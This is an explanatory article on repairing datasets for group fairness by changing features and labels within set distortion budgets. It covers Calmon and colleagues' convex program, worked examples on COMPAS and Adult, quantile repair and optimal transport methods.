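# Data repair for group fairness: changing features and labels within set budgets

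## What is a budgeted data repair, and why is one needed?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models that learn from past records to predict whether someone will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another offence. If past discrimination shaped the records, a model that fits them well will reproduce it. One response is a data repair, in which the holder of a dataset changes the data before anyone trains a model, so that predictions depend less on an attribute such as race or sex. The repair is budgeted when it sets explicit numerical limits on how much the records may change.

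Such a dataset has three parts. The features, X, are the recorded facts that a model uses for prediction, such as income, schooling or previous arrests. The label, Y, is the outcome to predict, which here is either positive (loan repaid, applicant hired) or negative. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership that outcomes should not depend on.

The running example is a small dataset of 100 people in group a, of whom 60 have a positive label, and 100 in group b, of whom 30 do. Comparable gaps occur in real data. In Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use as a standard test, the label records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that 31% of men and 11% of women did.

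### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Deleting A and training on the remaining features may not make a model fair, because those features can reveal A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. A feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute is a proxy. Postcodes were a proxy for race in American redlining, where lenders refused mortgages in districts with mostly minority residents and did not need to ask applicants their race. Several features together can also act as a proxy, even if none of them reveals the attribute alone. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give months of online activity as an example, and think that deleting the relevant fields of a Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide a person's sexual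 orientation.

Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the remaining features predict the sensitive attribute. They trained a classifier on those features and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on US criminal defendants.

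They also tested how biased labels affect a model when the data contains strong proxies. In the training part of Adult, they switched the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women to negative, then trained an ordinary model without sex as a feature and tested it on unaltered records. Before the switch, the model correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 8 percentage points. Afterwards, the gap was 21 points. The same change to COMPAS moved the gap from 17 points to 21, which is within the noise. When they removed the strongest proxies one at a time, biased labels did less damage.

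A feature that correlates with the group often carries real information about the label as well, so deleting the proxies too would lose both. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) mention in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* that deleting A may also conceal the discrimination. Nobody can compare the groups' outcomes once the group column is gone.

### Measuring dependence

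Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires that predictions be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ, this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The same test works on labels. In the example the rates are 0.6 and 0.3, a difference of 0.3.

The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, here 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. To reach the common threshold of 0.8, group b would need 48 positive labels instead of 30. The threshold comes from American employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the responsible commission is close to withdrawing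 these guidelines.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connected this ratio to the problem of proxies. In the example, someone who sees only the labels and guesses "a" for every positive and "b" for every negative is wrong for 40% of group a and 30% of group b. The average error is 35%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They proved that any decision rule that fails the 80% threshold lets someone guess the group this way with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the disadvantaged group's positive rate. With β = 0.3, the bound is 46%. It follows that if nobody can guess the group from the features that accurately, no model that uses only those features can fail the threshold at that β, which is the case for changing the data. The bound weakens as β falls, and it guarantees almost nothing for a rule that selects almost nobody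 from group b.

Equalized odds, or separation, is the main rival criterion. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence between predictions and the sensitive attribute among people with the same true label. With two labels, the groups must have equal true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model predicts as positive) and equal false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that it wrongly predicts as positive). A selection can fully satisfy one criterion while violating the other, as three ways of selecting people from the example dataset show.

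| Selection rule | Selected, a / b | Ratio | True positive rate, a / b | False positive rate, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the recorded label | 60 / 30 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 45 from each group, positive labels first | 45 / 45 | 1 | 0.75 / 1 | 0 / 0.21 |
| 45 from each group, positive labels from a, negative labels from b | 45 / 45 | 1 | 0.75 / 0 | 0 / 0.64 |

Copying the label satisfies equalized odds but fails parity badly. Hardt and colleagues criticize parity because it rules out even the perfect predictor when the label is correlated with A. Any rule that selects equal numbers from both groups has to contradict at least 30 of the 200 recorded labels. The bottom row shows their other objection, which they take from Dwork and colleagues. Parity depends only on how many people are selected from each group, so a firm can meet it by choosing qualified people from one group and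 unqualified people from the other.

The importance of the first complaint depends on where the labels came from. Equalized odds treats the recorded labels as correct, so it assumes that the groups' different rates of positive labels did not arise from bias (Pessach and Shmueli, 2020). If loan officers produced the labels unfairly, a predictor that copies them satisfies equalized odds perfectly but reproduces the unfairness. Someone who repairs labels has already decided not to assume they are correct. Calmon and colleagues accordingly aim for parity between groups and treat equal error rates as less relevant to their work, which concerns the data and not the model.

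Both criteria compare groups. Dwork and colleagues start from individuals instead, and ask that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people and a classifier M that gives each person a probability for every outcome. The requirement is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two people's outcome probabilities lie. This rules out abuses like the one in the bottom row, provided somebody can say who resembles whom, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying d is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

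Treating similar people similarly does not guarantee parity by itself, either. It provably does so only when the groups are already close in earthmover distance, the least total movement that turns one group's distribution into the other's. If most of group b is far from most of group a, similar treatment does not close the gap. A data repair brings the groups closer by changing the recorded data, so the amount of change also matters.

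### Where to intervene

Methods for reducing dependence act on the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the training data. It includes data repair and the milder technique of reweighing, which leaves every record unchanged but counts some more heavily than others. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, usually by adding a fairness constraint or a penalty for unfairness. Post-processing adjusts a trained model's predictions, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group.

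The choice depends a good deal on who controls the training and the decisions. In-processing requires control of the training. Post-processing requires control of the decisions and often knowledge of each person's group when the decision is made, which Pessach and Shmueli note may be unavailable for legal or privacy reasons. A statistics office or hospital network that releases records to outsiders may control neither, and it does not know who will use the data or which models they will train. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) study this setting in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*. A data manager repairs the dataset and distributes it, and end users fit whatever models they like. The manager wants those models to be about as fair and accurate as one the manager trained. Dwork and colleagues had also separated a trusted data owner from a vendor who need not be trusted, but in their scheme the owner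 also does the classifying, whereas in a data repair the owner releases the records.

A party that controls the whole pipeline has less reason to start with the data. Pessach and Shmueli warn that the final accuracy is highly uncertain because pre-processing is not tailored to any particular model. They thought post-processing typically did worse still, because it comes so late, but a more recent study found otherwise. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared methods of all three kinds on synthetic versions of four datasets, generated under differential privacy (a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can influence the release). Adjusting the outputs tended to give a steadier balance between fairness and accuracy, while reweighing reliably improved parity but often measurably reduced accuracy. These results come from a special setting, and a data holder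 who never sees the outputs cannot adjust them anyway. Still, data repair is not the best method everywhere, and its advantage is that it can be used when the other methods can't.

### What a repair has to do

A repair replaces the features and label of each record, (X, Y), with repaired versions, (X̃, Ỹ). Calmon and colleagues leave A unchanged. The repair map is the rule that turns an original record into a repaired one. It may be random, so two people with identical records can receive different repaired records.

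Calmon and colleagues place three requirements on the map. First, repaired labels should depend little on the sensitive attribute, so a dependence limit, ε, caps the difference between the groups' positive rates. Second, each repaired record should stay near its original. Distortion is a numerical measure of the change, which might be huge if a very low credit score became a very high one, and the distortion budget is the most distortion the map may introduce. The third requirement, utility, is that the repaired dataset as a whole should resemble the original, so that a model trained on it is not too different from one trained on the old data.

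A repair needs a distortion budget even if it makes the groups equal and the dataset as a whole still looks right. Calmon and colleagues give an example of a worthless map that meets both of those other demands perfectly.

One way to reach parity in the example is to replace each of the 200 people's records with the features and label of someone drawn at random from all 200. Since 90 of the 200 labels are positive, everyone then has a 45% chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. The overall distribution of features and labels also stays the same, apart from random variation, because every new record is drawn from it. But this map changes 99 of the 200 labels on average, while parity needs only 30 changes, and a person's new record has nothing to do with that person.

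Later applicants fare no better. In the scheme of Calmon and colleagues, new applicants' features also pass through the map before reaching the model, so the model would score someone with a spotless repayment history on a stranger's history. Skipping that step brings the gap back. The random draws preserve the overall link between features and labels, so the model learns roughly what it would have learned from the original data with A deleted, and applicants' real features still contain proxies for A.

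Degenerate repairs also occur in practice. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) tests four pre-processing methods on standard datasets. In a German credit dataset, Learned Fair Representations, which re-encodes records in a form meant to hide the group, gave a positive label to all 1,000 applicants, where 700 had one originally. The ratio is then exactly 1, but a lender can learn nothing from the result. The method of Calmon and colleagues raised the ratio in the Adult dataset from 0.36 to 0.82, while the share of positive labels rose only from 23.9% to 25.2%. A strict utility requirement would have ruled out the uniform labels because they change the overall distribution so much, but it would not rule out the random draw. Preventing that requires a limit on how much each record can change.

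Calmon and colleagues set such a limit, c, for each kind of record, that is, each combination of group, features and label. Sohn and colleagues use looser limits, δX and δY, on the average change in features and in labels. In the example, let distortion be 1 if a label changes and 0 if it does not, and let c = 0.2 for every record. The expected distortion of a record is then the probability that its label flips. The random draw flips positive labels 55% of the time and negative ones 45% of the time, far over the limit. A map that flips positive labels in group a and negative labels in group b, each with probability 0.2, stays within it. On average, this map leaves 48 positive labels in group a and 44 in group b, a ratio of 0.92. Finding the best map within limits of this sort is, under mild conditions, a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably.

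## How can an optimiser choose changes to features and labels within set limits?

Calmon and colleagues set out this program in 2017, first in a preprint and then, with new experiments, in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS. Earlier methods reweighted datasets or altered individual records to reduce discrimination, but set no explicit limit on how much each person's record could change. The closest was Learned Fair Representations, the method that gave all 1,000 German credit applicants a positive label. It discourages large changes to the features, but it does not account for changes to the label, and it measures usefulness with one particular classifier. Calmon and colleagues wanted a repair that covers features and labels together and does not depend on which classifier is used later.

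### The full problem

The program applies to discrete data, in which each feature takes one of a limited list of values and the label is 0 or 1, so a repair map is a table of probabilities. The table has a row for each kind of original record (a, x, y) and a column for each possible repaired record (x̃, ỹ). The entry R(x̃, ỹ | a, x, y) is the probability that (a, x, y) becomes (x̃, ỹ). To repair a dataset, its holder replaces each person's record with one drawn at random using the probabilities in its row.

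The data supply p(a, x, y), the share of people with each combination of values. A solver then looks for the table R that will

minimise Δ( p(X̃, Ỹ), p(X, Y) )

subject to

J( P(Ỹ = y | A = a), q(y) ) ≤ ε for every group a and label y,

E[ dist((x, y), (X̃, Ỹ)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y ] ≤ c for every combination (a, x, y),

with no negative entries in R and every row summing to 1. Both ε and c can vary from one line to the next, so a data holder may give some kinds of record a larger budget than others.

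The quantity Δ measures how far the repaired dataset as a whole is from the original. Calmon and colleagues use two versions, total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. It equals the smallest share of records that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is the average, over the original data, of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. Both are zero only when the distributions are identical.

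Δ compares features and labels for everybody together. It must leave the group out because the repair is meant to change the link between group and label. Calmon and colleagues minimise Δ and limit dependence and distortion because they find it more natural to set bounds on those two. They rely on a small Δ to keep later models close to the old ones. A NIPS reviewer of *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) asked whether this could be proved, and suspected that the answer depends on the kind of classifier. The published paper has no theorem on this.

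### The dependence limit

The relative gap between a group's rate p and the target rate q is J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|. If the group's rate is 33% and the target is 30%, J is 0.1.

The dependence limit comes in two forms. In the target form, which appears above, every group's rate has to lie close to a common target. In the pairwise form, every group's rate has to lie close to every other group's:

J( P(Ỹ = y | A = a₁), P(Ỹ = y | A = a₂) ) ≤ ε for every pair of groups and each label y.

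The pairwise form needs no target, but the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of groups. It is also stricter for the same ε. The disparate impact ratio cannot fall below 1/(1 + ε) in the pairwise form, so the 80% rule corresponds to ε = 0.25. In the target form, one group may lie above the target and another below it, so the ratio can fall to (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and guaranteeing 80% requires an ε of about 0.11.

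Calmon and colleagues also prove that when repaired labels meet a target of this form, anyone guessing a person's group from the repaired label will be right at most 1 + ε times as often as someone who always names the largest group. In the running example, the groups are equal in size, so always naming the same group is right 50% of the time. Guessing from the original labels raises that to 65%. With ε = 0.1, guessing from the repaired labels could be right at most 55% of the time.

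Calmon and colleagues choose the original overall rate, 45% in the example, as the target, and admit that this may perpetuate bias already in the dataset. They regard the choice of a fairer target as largely an open question. In the conference version, they warn that the relative gap, J, may be needlessly strict when rates are low. Positive rates of 1% and 1.2% differ by only a fifth of a percentage point, but J is 0.2.

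With several sensitive attributes, the limit can apply to every combination, such as black women or white men, or to one attribute at a time. Calmon and colleagues apply it to combinations, which is stricter, although they note that legal rules usually consider attributes one at a time. A data holder can also apply the limit within segments of the population, such as applicants to the same university department. This guards against Simpson's paradox, in which a gap in the totals disappears or reverses within each department because the groups applied to different departments. The segments must be large enough to give reliable rates. Calmon and colleagues left experiments on this variant to later work.

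The dependence limit applies only to the repaired labels, so changing somebody's features can never help to meet it. The optimiser changes features because this can reduce Δ. For example, if the map changes many young people's labels from 1 to 0, the dataset loses young people with label 1. Moving some other records between age bands can then bring the overall distribution back towards the original. The program does not directly prevent the repaired features from revealing the group.

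### The distortion budget

The function dist assigns a penalty to every possible change of a record, with zero for no change. The budget c caps the expected penalty for each row of the table. If c is 0.5 and flipping a label has a penalty of 2, the map may flip that label with probability up to 0.25, provided it makes no other penalised change to the same kind of record. Because the cap applies to each row separately, a repair cannot offset large changes to rare kinds of record with small changes to common ones, as it could under the average limits of Sohn and colleagues.

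A data holder can forbid changes in two ways. Setting a row's budget to zero rules out every penalised change to records with that combination of group, features and label. An infinite penalty rules out only the change it is attached to. A bank could, for example, put an infinite penalty on any change to schooling and finite penalties on changes to recorded income. In the solver, an infinite penalty means fixing the forbidden entries of R at zero. A very large finite penalty has nearly the same effect. With a budget of c = 0.5, a change with a penalty of 10,000 can happen to at most one in 20,000 records of that kind.

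The costs can also be 0 for an acceptable change and 1 for an undesirable one. The expected cost is then the probability of an undesirable change, and c is the limit on that probability. This version is probably the easiest to explain to someone outside the field, because a limit such as "no more than a 5% chance that we alter your recorded age" doesn't require a scale of costs.

### Why a solver can find the best map

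The unknowns in the problem are the entries of R. The repaired distribution of features and labels is

p(x̃, ỹ) = Σ p(a, x, y) R(x̃, ỹ | a, x, y),

where the sum runs over all original combinations. Since the data fix p(a, x, y), this is linear in R. Each group's repaired rate is linear in R for the same reason, and so is the expected distortion, which is a sum of fixed costs weighted by entries of R. The pairwise limit becomes linear too once it takes the form

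(1 − ε) P(Ỹ = y | A = a₂) ≤ P(Ỹ = y | A = a₁) ≤ (1 + ε) P(Ỹ = y | A = a₂).

If two tables both satisfy these limits, a data holder could toss a coin for each record to decide which table to use. The resulting mixture is itself a repair map, and it also satisfies the limits because each limit is linear. If Δ is convex, as total variation and KL divergence are, the mixture's Δ is no larger than the average of the two tables' values. In a problem with these properties, if no small change to the table improves it, no large change will either, so a solver that works by small improvements ends at the best possible map. Calmon and colleagues prove convexity for a wide family of distances Δ, and for any J whose limit defines a convex set of rates. With total variation and the relative gap, the problem is a linear program, the simplest kind to solve.

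This argument depends on the map being random. If the map had to send each kind of record to one fixed replacement, in the example it would have to flip all 60 positive labels in group a or none of them, and a mixture of two maps would not count as a map. The optimiser would have to search a huge number of separate combinations. The convexity is mathematically obvious, as one NIPS reviewer said, but it let Calmon and colleagues run all their conference experiments in minutes on a standard laptop with an off-the-shelf solver.

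### Label flips in the example dataset

Let a repair of the running example, with its 100 people in each group, change labels only, at a cost of 1 per flip, so that c is the greatest probability with which any label may flip. If the map spends the whole budget on turning positive labels negative in group a and negative ones positive in group b, the expected numbers of positive labels are

group a: 60(1 − c), group b: 30 + 70c.

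| Budget c | Positive labels, a / b | Ratio | Labels changed, of 200 | Smallest feasible ε (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 54 / 37 | 0.69 | 13 | 0.46 |
| 0.153 | 50.8 / 40.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 48 / 44 | 0.92 | 26 | 0.09 |
| 0.231 | 46.2 / 46.2 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 |

A budget of 0.1 may sound generous, since it lets one label in ten change, but it leaves the ratio at 0.69 and no optimiser can do better. The 80% rule needs c of about 0.153 and parity about 0.231. For any two positive rates r_a > r_b and any required ratio τ above the current one, the smallest workable budget is

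c = (τ r_a − r_b) / (τ r_a + 1 − r_b).

The example also shows the effect of minimising Δ. At c = 0.231, only one map reaches parity, and it raises the overall share of positive labels from 45% to 46.2%, giving a total variation distance of about 0.012. With a budget of 0.25, the solver can instead flip a quarter of group a's positive labels and about 21% of group b's negative ones. Both groups then end at exactly 45%, the overall share does not change, and Δ is zero, so a larger budget cannot reduce it further.

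Forbidding one direction of change means the repair needs a much larger budget. Suppose the data holder puts an infinite penalty on turning a positive label into a negative one. Group a stays at 60 positive labels, so group b needs 48 to satisfy the 80% rule, which takes c = 0.257. Parity takes c = 0.429 and raises the overall positive share from 45% to 60%.

### The preprint's experiments

In the preprint, Calmon and colleagues repaired about 5,000 records from COMPAS. The label recorded whether the person re-offended, and the sensitive attributes were race and sex, combined into four groups. The features were age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), the degree of the charge (felony or misdemeanour) and the number of prior crimes (none, 1 to 3, more than 3). They set Δ to KL divergence and used the pairwise dependence limit.

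They set the penalties by judgement. Moving a record to the neighbouring band of age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 1. Changing the degree of the charge carried a penalty of 2, as did changing the label from "re-offended" to "did not". Jumping two bands carried a penalty of 10,000, as did marking someone who had not re-offended as a re-offender. They squared the feature penalties before adding them, so that one big change counted for more than several small ones.

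With a budget of c = 0.25 for everyone, they solved the program for a range of ε. When ε was above about 0.59, the original data already satisfied the limit, so the best map left every record unchanged. As ε fell below that, the repaired distribution moved smoothly away from the original, until at around 0.2 the program had no solution.

They then raised the budget to 0.5 and set ε to 0.1, which gave a KL divergence of 0.021. The recorded re-offending rates changed as follows.

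| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The penalties explain this pattern. White women had the lowest rate, and the map could hardly raise it because adding a re-offence label carried a penalty of 10,000. Every other group's rate therefore had to be within 10% of 0.367, or at most 0.404. African-American women already met this limit. The map lowered the rates for both groups of men only to the limit, since lowering them further would have changed the data more for no gain. For African-American men, this meant erasing almost a third of the recorded re-offences.

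However, these numbers do not fit the penalties given in the text. If erasing a re-offence carries a penalty of 2, a budget of 0.5 lets the map erase at most a quarter of them, and the rate for African-American men could fall only to 0.445. A penalty of 1 would allow the rate to reach 0.404. It would also put the smallest feasible ε for c = 0.25 at about 0.21, close to the value at which the solver stopped finding solutions. The experiment probably used a different penalty from the one described, and anyone reusing these settings should check them first.

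The table R also shows which records the repair changes. Among young African-American men who had re-offended, the most common outcome was no change, followed by a change of label and then a move to the 25-to-45 age band. The same kinds of change were less likely for young white men who had re-offended. The age moves raised the re-offending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, even though the map had marked almost nobody as a new re-offender, because records of younger men who had re-offended moved into their category. Anyone who studies the repaired data by age would therefore find a pattern that the repair partly created.

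The preprint's second experiment used the Adult dataset, with race and sex as sensitive attributes, age in decades and education in years as features, and high income as the label. Calmon and colleagues chose the target form of the dependence limit, with ε = 0.15 and the overall high-income rate as the target. The best map changed the distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.007. It raised women's rate of high incomes, most strongly for educated older women and for younger women with only eight years of schooling, and lowered men's by much smaller amounts. Minorities gained less than women, partly because that category contains both men and women. With ε = 0.15, the target form guarantees a ratio of only 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74, so it does not ensure compliance with the 80% rule.

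### The conference experiments

For the conference paper, Calmon and colleagues instead measured how accurate a classifier remains after training on the repaired data. They used one binary sensitive attribute per dataset, race in COMPAS and sex in Adult, because Learned Fair Representations, the main method they compared against, can handle only one binary attribute. They switched Δ to total variation, used the pairwise limit with ε at 0.05 and 0.1, and trained logistic regression and random forest classifiers.

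The COMPAS penalties stayed the same, but the budgets now depended on race, at 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. The program mostly erases re-offences and must erase more of them in the group with the higher rate, so it makes sense to allow that group more change. The larger budget also gives that group's records less protection from distortion.

For Adult they replaced the cost scale with limits on the probability of particular changes.

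| Change to a record | Greatest probability |
|---|---|
| Income lowered, age unchanged, education raised by at most one year | 0.1 |
| Age changed by a decade, education raised by at most one year | 0.05 |
| Age changed by more than a decade, or education lowered, or raised by more than one year | 0 |

This list does not include raising a recorded income from low to high with age and education unchanged, so that change counts as no distortion. The program can therefore always satisfy the pairwise limit on Adult, however small ε is, by raising the incomes of the poorer group. Only the objective of staying close to the original distribution limits these changes. A data holder who wants a budget on every label has to count changes in both directions as distortion.

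Calmon and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, this time for ranking people with label 1 above people with label 0. They measured discrimination by J, the relative gap between the groups' predicted rates on test records, whose features had also passed through the map. They compared their repair with leaving the data alone, dropping the sensitive attribute, and using Learned Fair Representations with its recommended settings.

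On COMPAS, dropping race barely reduced accuracy and removed some of the discrimination, but far from all. The repair brought the gap close to the chosen ε. Learned Fair Representations also reduced the gap, and lost less accuracy than the repair did. Calmon and colleagues suggest this is because it can use any new representation of a person, while their own map has to produce records in the original format and stay within the budget. They say a looser budget could recover some accuracy, if the data holder accepts the extra distortion.

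The comparison differed on Adult. Dropping sex already reduced discrimination a good deal, and the repair brought it closer to ε, again with a loss of accuracy. Learned Fair Representations barely reduced the gap at its recommended settings, while other settings reduced it more but greatly reduced accuracy. Calmon and colleagues do not claim to outperform it. They argue that the advantage of their method is that a single number, ε, controls discrimination directly, and the data holder can see and set the limits on distortion.

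One NIPS reviewer called the comparison unfair because nobody had tuned the rival method. A second thought it was probably fair, but pointed out that nobody had tuned either method, so it could not show each at its best. Another thought that Learned Fair Representations looked better on COMPAS, and that the repair's loss of AUC on both datasets was much bigger than the difference between a simple linear model and a random forest. The paper's abstract, by contrast, describes a "small cost in classification accuracy". The reviewer's comparison is more informative, because practitioners care about the choice between those two models. Still, the experiments used two datasets with two or three features each, and budgets that the researchers picked for demonstration, so they cannot establish how much accuracy a well-chosen repair would lose.

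### When the limits conflict

A small ε can require more label changes than a small c allows, so some pairs of limits have no solution. One NIPS reviewer criticised the paper for leaving this to its supplement, and another asked whether it means something about a dataset if fairness requires too much distortion. In the label-flip example it does, because parity is impossible below c = 0.231, a threshold that depends only on the two groups' positive rates. When the program has no solution, the gap between the groups is too wide to close with the changes the data holder will accept.

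A data holder can usually find out whether a solution exists before building the full table. Feature changes do not help to meet the dependence limit, so the data holder need only consider label changes, as long as changing a label alone costs no more than changing it together with some features. If a flip costs k, the map can flip the labels of at most a share c/k of each kind of record, and the formulas from the example then give the smallest feasible ε. In a short guide to the software, Calmon and colleagues explain that it also checks whether a solution exists before going any further.

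Feasibility can also vary from one copy of a dataset to another. In *SAFES*, Giddens, Lang and Liu (2024) combined the 2017 program with differential privacy. They generated noisy synthetic records, then repaired them with the version of the program in AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods. With heavy noise and a dependence limit of 0.08 on COMPAS, about 30% of their attempts had no solution. Random noise shifts the groups' recorded rates, so limits that work for one noisy copy may fail for the next. They advise taking the smallest ε for which a solution exists, unless the data lose too much usefulness at that point.

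Giddens and colleagues also varied the budgets on Adult, across 54 combinations of settings. At ε = 0.1, the budgets made little difference to the data's usefulness. At the stricter ε = 0.025, allowing more changes of income from high to low kept the variables' individual distributions closer to the original, while allowing more changes of age and education generally moved them further away. They think the program used many small label changes in place of fewer drastic ones. A larger budget can never worsen the program's Δ, since every earlier map is still available. But Δ describes all the variables jointly, so the distribution of a single column can move further from the original even while Δ falls.

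### Discrete data and a growing table

The method needs each feature to have a small number of possible values, so ages, incomes and scores must first be grouped into bands, which loses information before the repair starts. Giddens and colleagues partly blame the banding, and the small number of features they could include, for classifiers that fell short of the best results on the same datasets. Banding also makes the distortion measure crude. In COMPAS, changing a defendant's age from 24 to 25 crosses a boundary and counts as much as changing it from 18 to 44, while changing it from 26 to 44 does not count at all.

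The number of features is a harder limit. The preprint's COMPAS experiment has 18 combinations of feature values, two labels and four groups, so the table R has 144 rows, 36 columns and 5,184 entries. Each additional feature with three values would triple both the rows and the columns, making the table nine times larger, so adding just one would bring it to 46,656 entries.

In *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019) timed the program on a laptop-class machine. It took 25 seconds on a small version of COMPAS with 144 possible records and 62 seconds on a version of Adult with 504. They could not run it on a version of COMPAS with 19 attributes, which allows about 140 billion different records. The number of people in the dataset affects the running time much less. Giddens and colleagues' whole procedure, including the privacy step, took 21 seconds for 10,000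 people with five variables and 35 seconds for almost 49,000. With three variables, it took 7 seconds at either size.

Celis and colleagues avoid the size problem. Their method learns a fairer distribution over all possible records but describes it with one parameter per attribute, so it never has to list them all, and it processed the large COMPAS dataset in 40 seconds. It then draws artificial people from that distribution. These people do not correspond to anyone in the original data, so there are no record-by-record changes to measure or to limit with a distortion budget.

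Anyone using the budget must therefore select a handful of features, group their values into bands, and set a penalty for every kind of change. Setting the penalties takes the most judgement. A NIPS reviewer called this choice both a strength and a limitation, because experts can fit the penalties to the application but have no guidelines or defaults to start from. In both versions of the paper, the researchers chose the penalties themselves for demonstration. The gap between the stated and apparent penalty in the COMPAS experiment shows how much can depend on one of them, since halving the penalty for erasing a re-offence doubles the number of labels that the same budget allows the map to change.

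## What can be repaired by changing only features, only labels or only weights?

Methods that change only the features, only the labels or only the weight of each record avoid the large table in Calmon and colleagues' program, and most of them need no list of penalties. However, they don't let the data holder set a distortion budget. The data holder instead chooses how strong the repair should be, or how small a gap should remain, and that choice determines the amount of change.

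### Moving a feature to a common distribution

Feldman and colleagues repair numerical features one at a time and leave the labels unchanged. Suppose three people in group a have credit scores of 600, 650 and 700, and three in group b have 540, 590 and 640. The repair finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the scores at that rank in all the groups, and takes the median as the target. With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so the targets here are 570, 620 and 670.

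| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, original | 600 | 650 | 700 |
| Group b, original | 540 | 590 | 640 |
| Common target | 570 | 620 | 670 |
| Group a, half repaired | 585 | 635 | 685 |
| Group b, half repaired | 555 | 605 | 655 |

After this quantile repair, both groups have the same three scores, so a person's score no longer helps predict their group. Any rule that uses only the score selects both groups at the same rate. The repair keeps the order within each group, so an employer who picks the best scores still gets the people who ranked highest in their own group. Feldman and colleagues also prove that, of all the distributions the groups could share, this one has the smallest total earthmover distance from the groups' original distributions.

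Real groups differ in size, so their ranks do not line up one to one. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues split every group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members, and use each bucket's median score. They drop features whose values have no natural order to rank by. To repair for race and sex together, they treat each combination as its own group.

A full repair can also remove information that a model needs. On the German credit dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than a coin toss, though on Adult it fell only from 74% to 72%. A data holder may therefore prefer to stop part of the way. The repair degree, λ, sets how far:

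repaired score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × target score.

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the repair is complete. At λ = 0.5, the gap between the groups in the example halves from 60 points to 30.

The repair degree λ does not by itself limit distortion, because distortion also depends on how far apart the groups' scores are. At λ = 0.5, everyone in the example moves by 15 points. If group b's scores were 300 points below group a's instead of 60, the same λ would move everyone by 75. Feldman and colleagues prove that, in general, a group's distribution moves by λ times its earthmover distance from the target. A data holder who measures this distance first can therefore choose λ to fit a budget. In the example, a budget that limits the average change to 10 points allows λ = 1/3, which leaves a gap of 40 points.

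Even then, the limit applies to the group's average, not to each person. Feldman and colleagues illustrate their method with invented SAT scores, in which women average 550, men average 400, and women's scores are twice as spread out as men's. Full repair lowers an average woman's score by 75 points but lowers a woman's score of 750 by 125.

They also propose a version that moves people through the ranks of the existing values, so it never creates a new score. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group. They conjecture but do not prove that more repair always makes the result fairer.

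### Features that reveal the group together

Repairing features one at a time can miss dependence between group and features that appears only when the features are combined. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half of each group has high savings. In group a the high earners have high savings, while in group b the low earners do. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so quantile repair changes nothing, yet anyone who sees both features can always identify the group. More generally, the repair keeps each person's rank within their group on every feature, so it preserves any pattern in who ranks high on several features.

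To remove such patterns, a repair has to move whole records. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018), which later papers usually cite as Gordaliza and colleagues (2019), does this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. A transport plan sets how much of each record in one group goes to each record in the other. The optimal plan minimises the average squared distance travelled, and the square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. With a single feature, the optimal plan matches people by rank, as quantile repair does.

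The common target is the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions. It minimises the sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups' distributions, weighted by each group's share of the population. For two groups, the repair replaces both records in a matched pair with their weighted average. In the credit example, groups of equal size again give target values of 570, 620 and 670. If group a made up three quarters of the population, the target values would be 585, 635 and 685, and the smaller group would move three times as far as the larger one.

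In the income and savings example, one plan with the smallest total change to the data pairs each person in group a with someone in group b who has the same income, and sets both people's savings halfway between high and low. The groups then have identical records, but everybody has the same savings, so that feature no longer provides any information.

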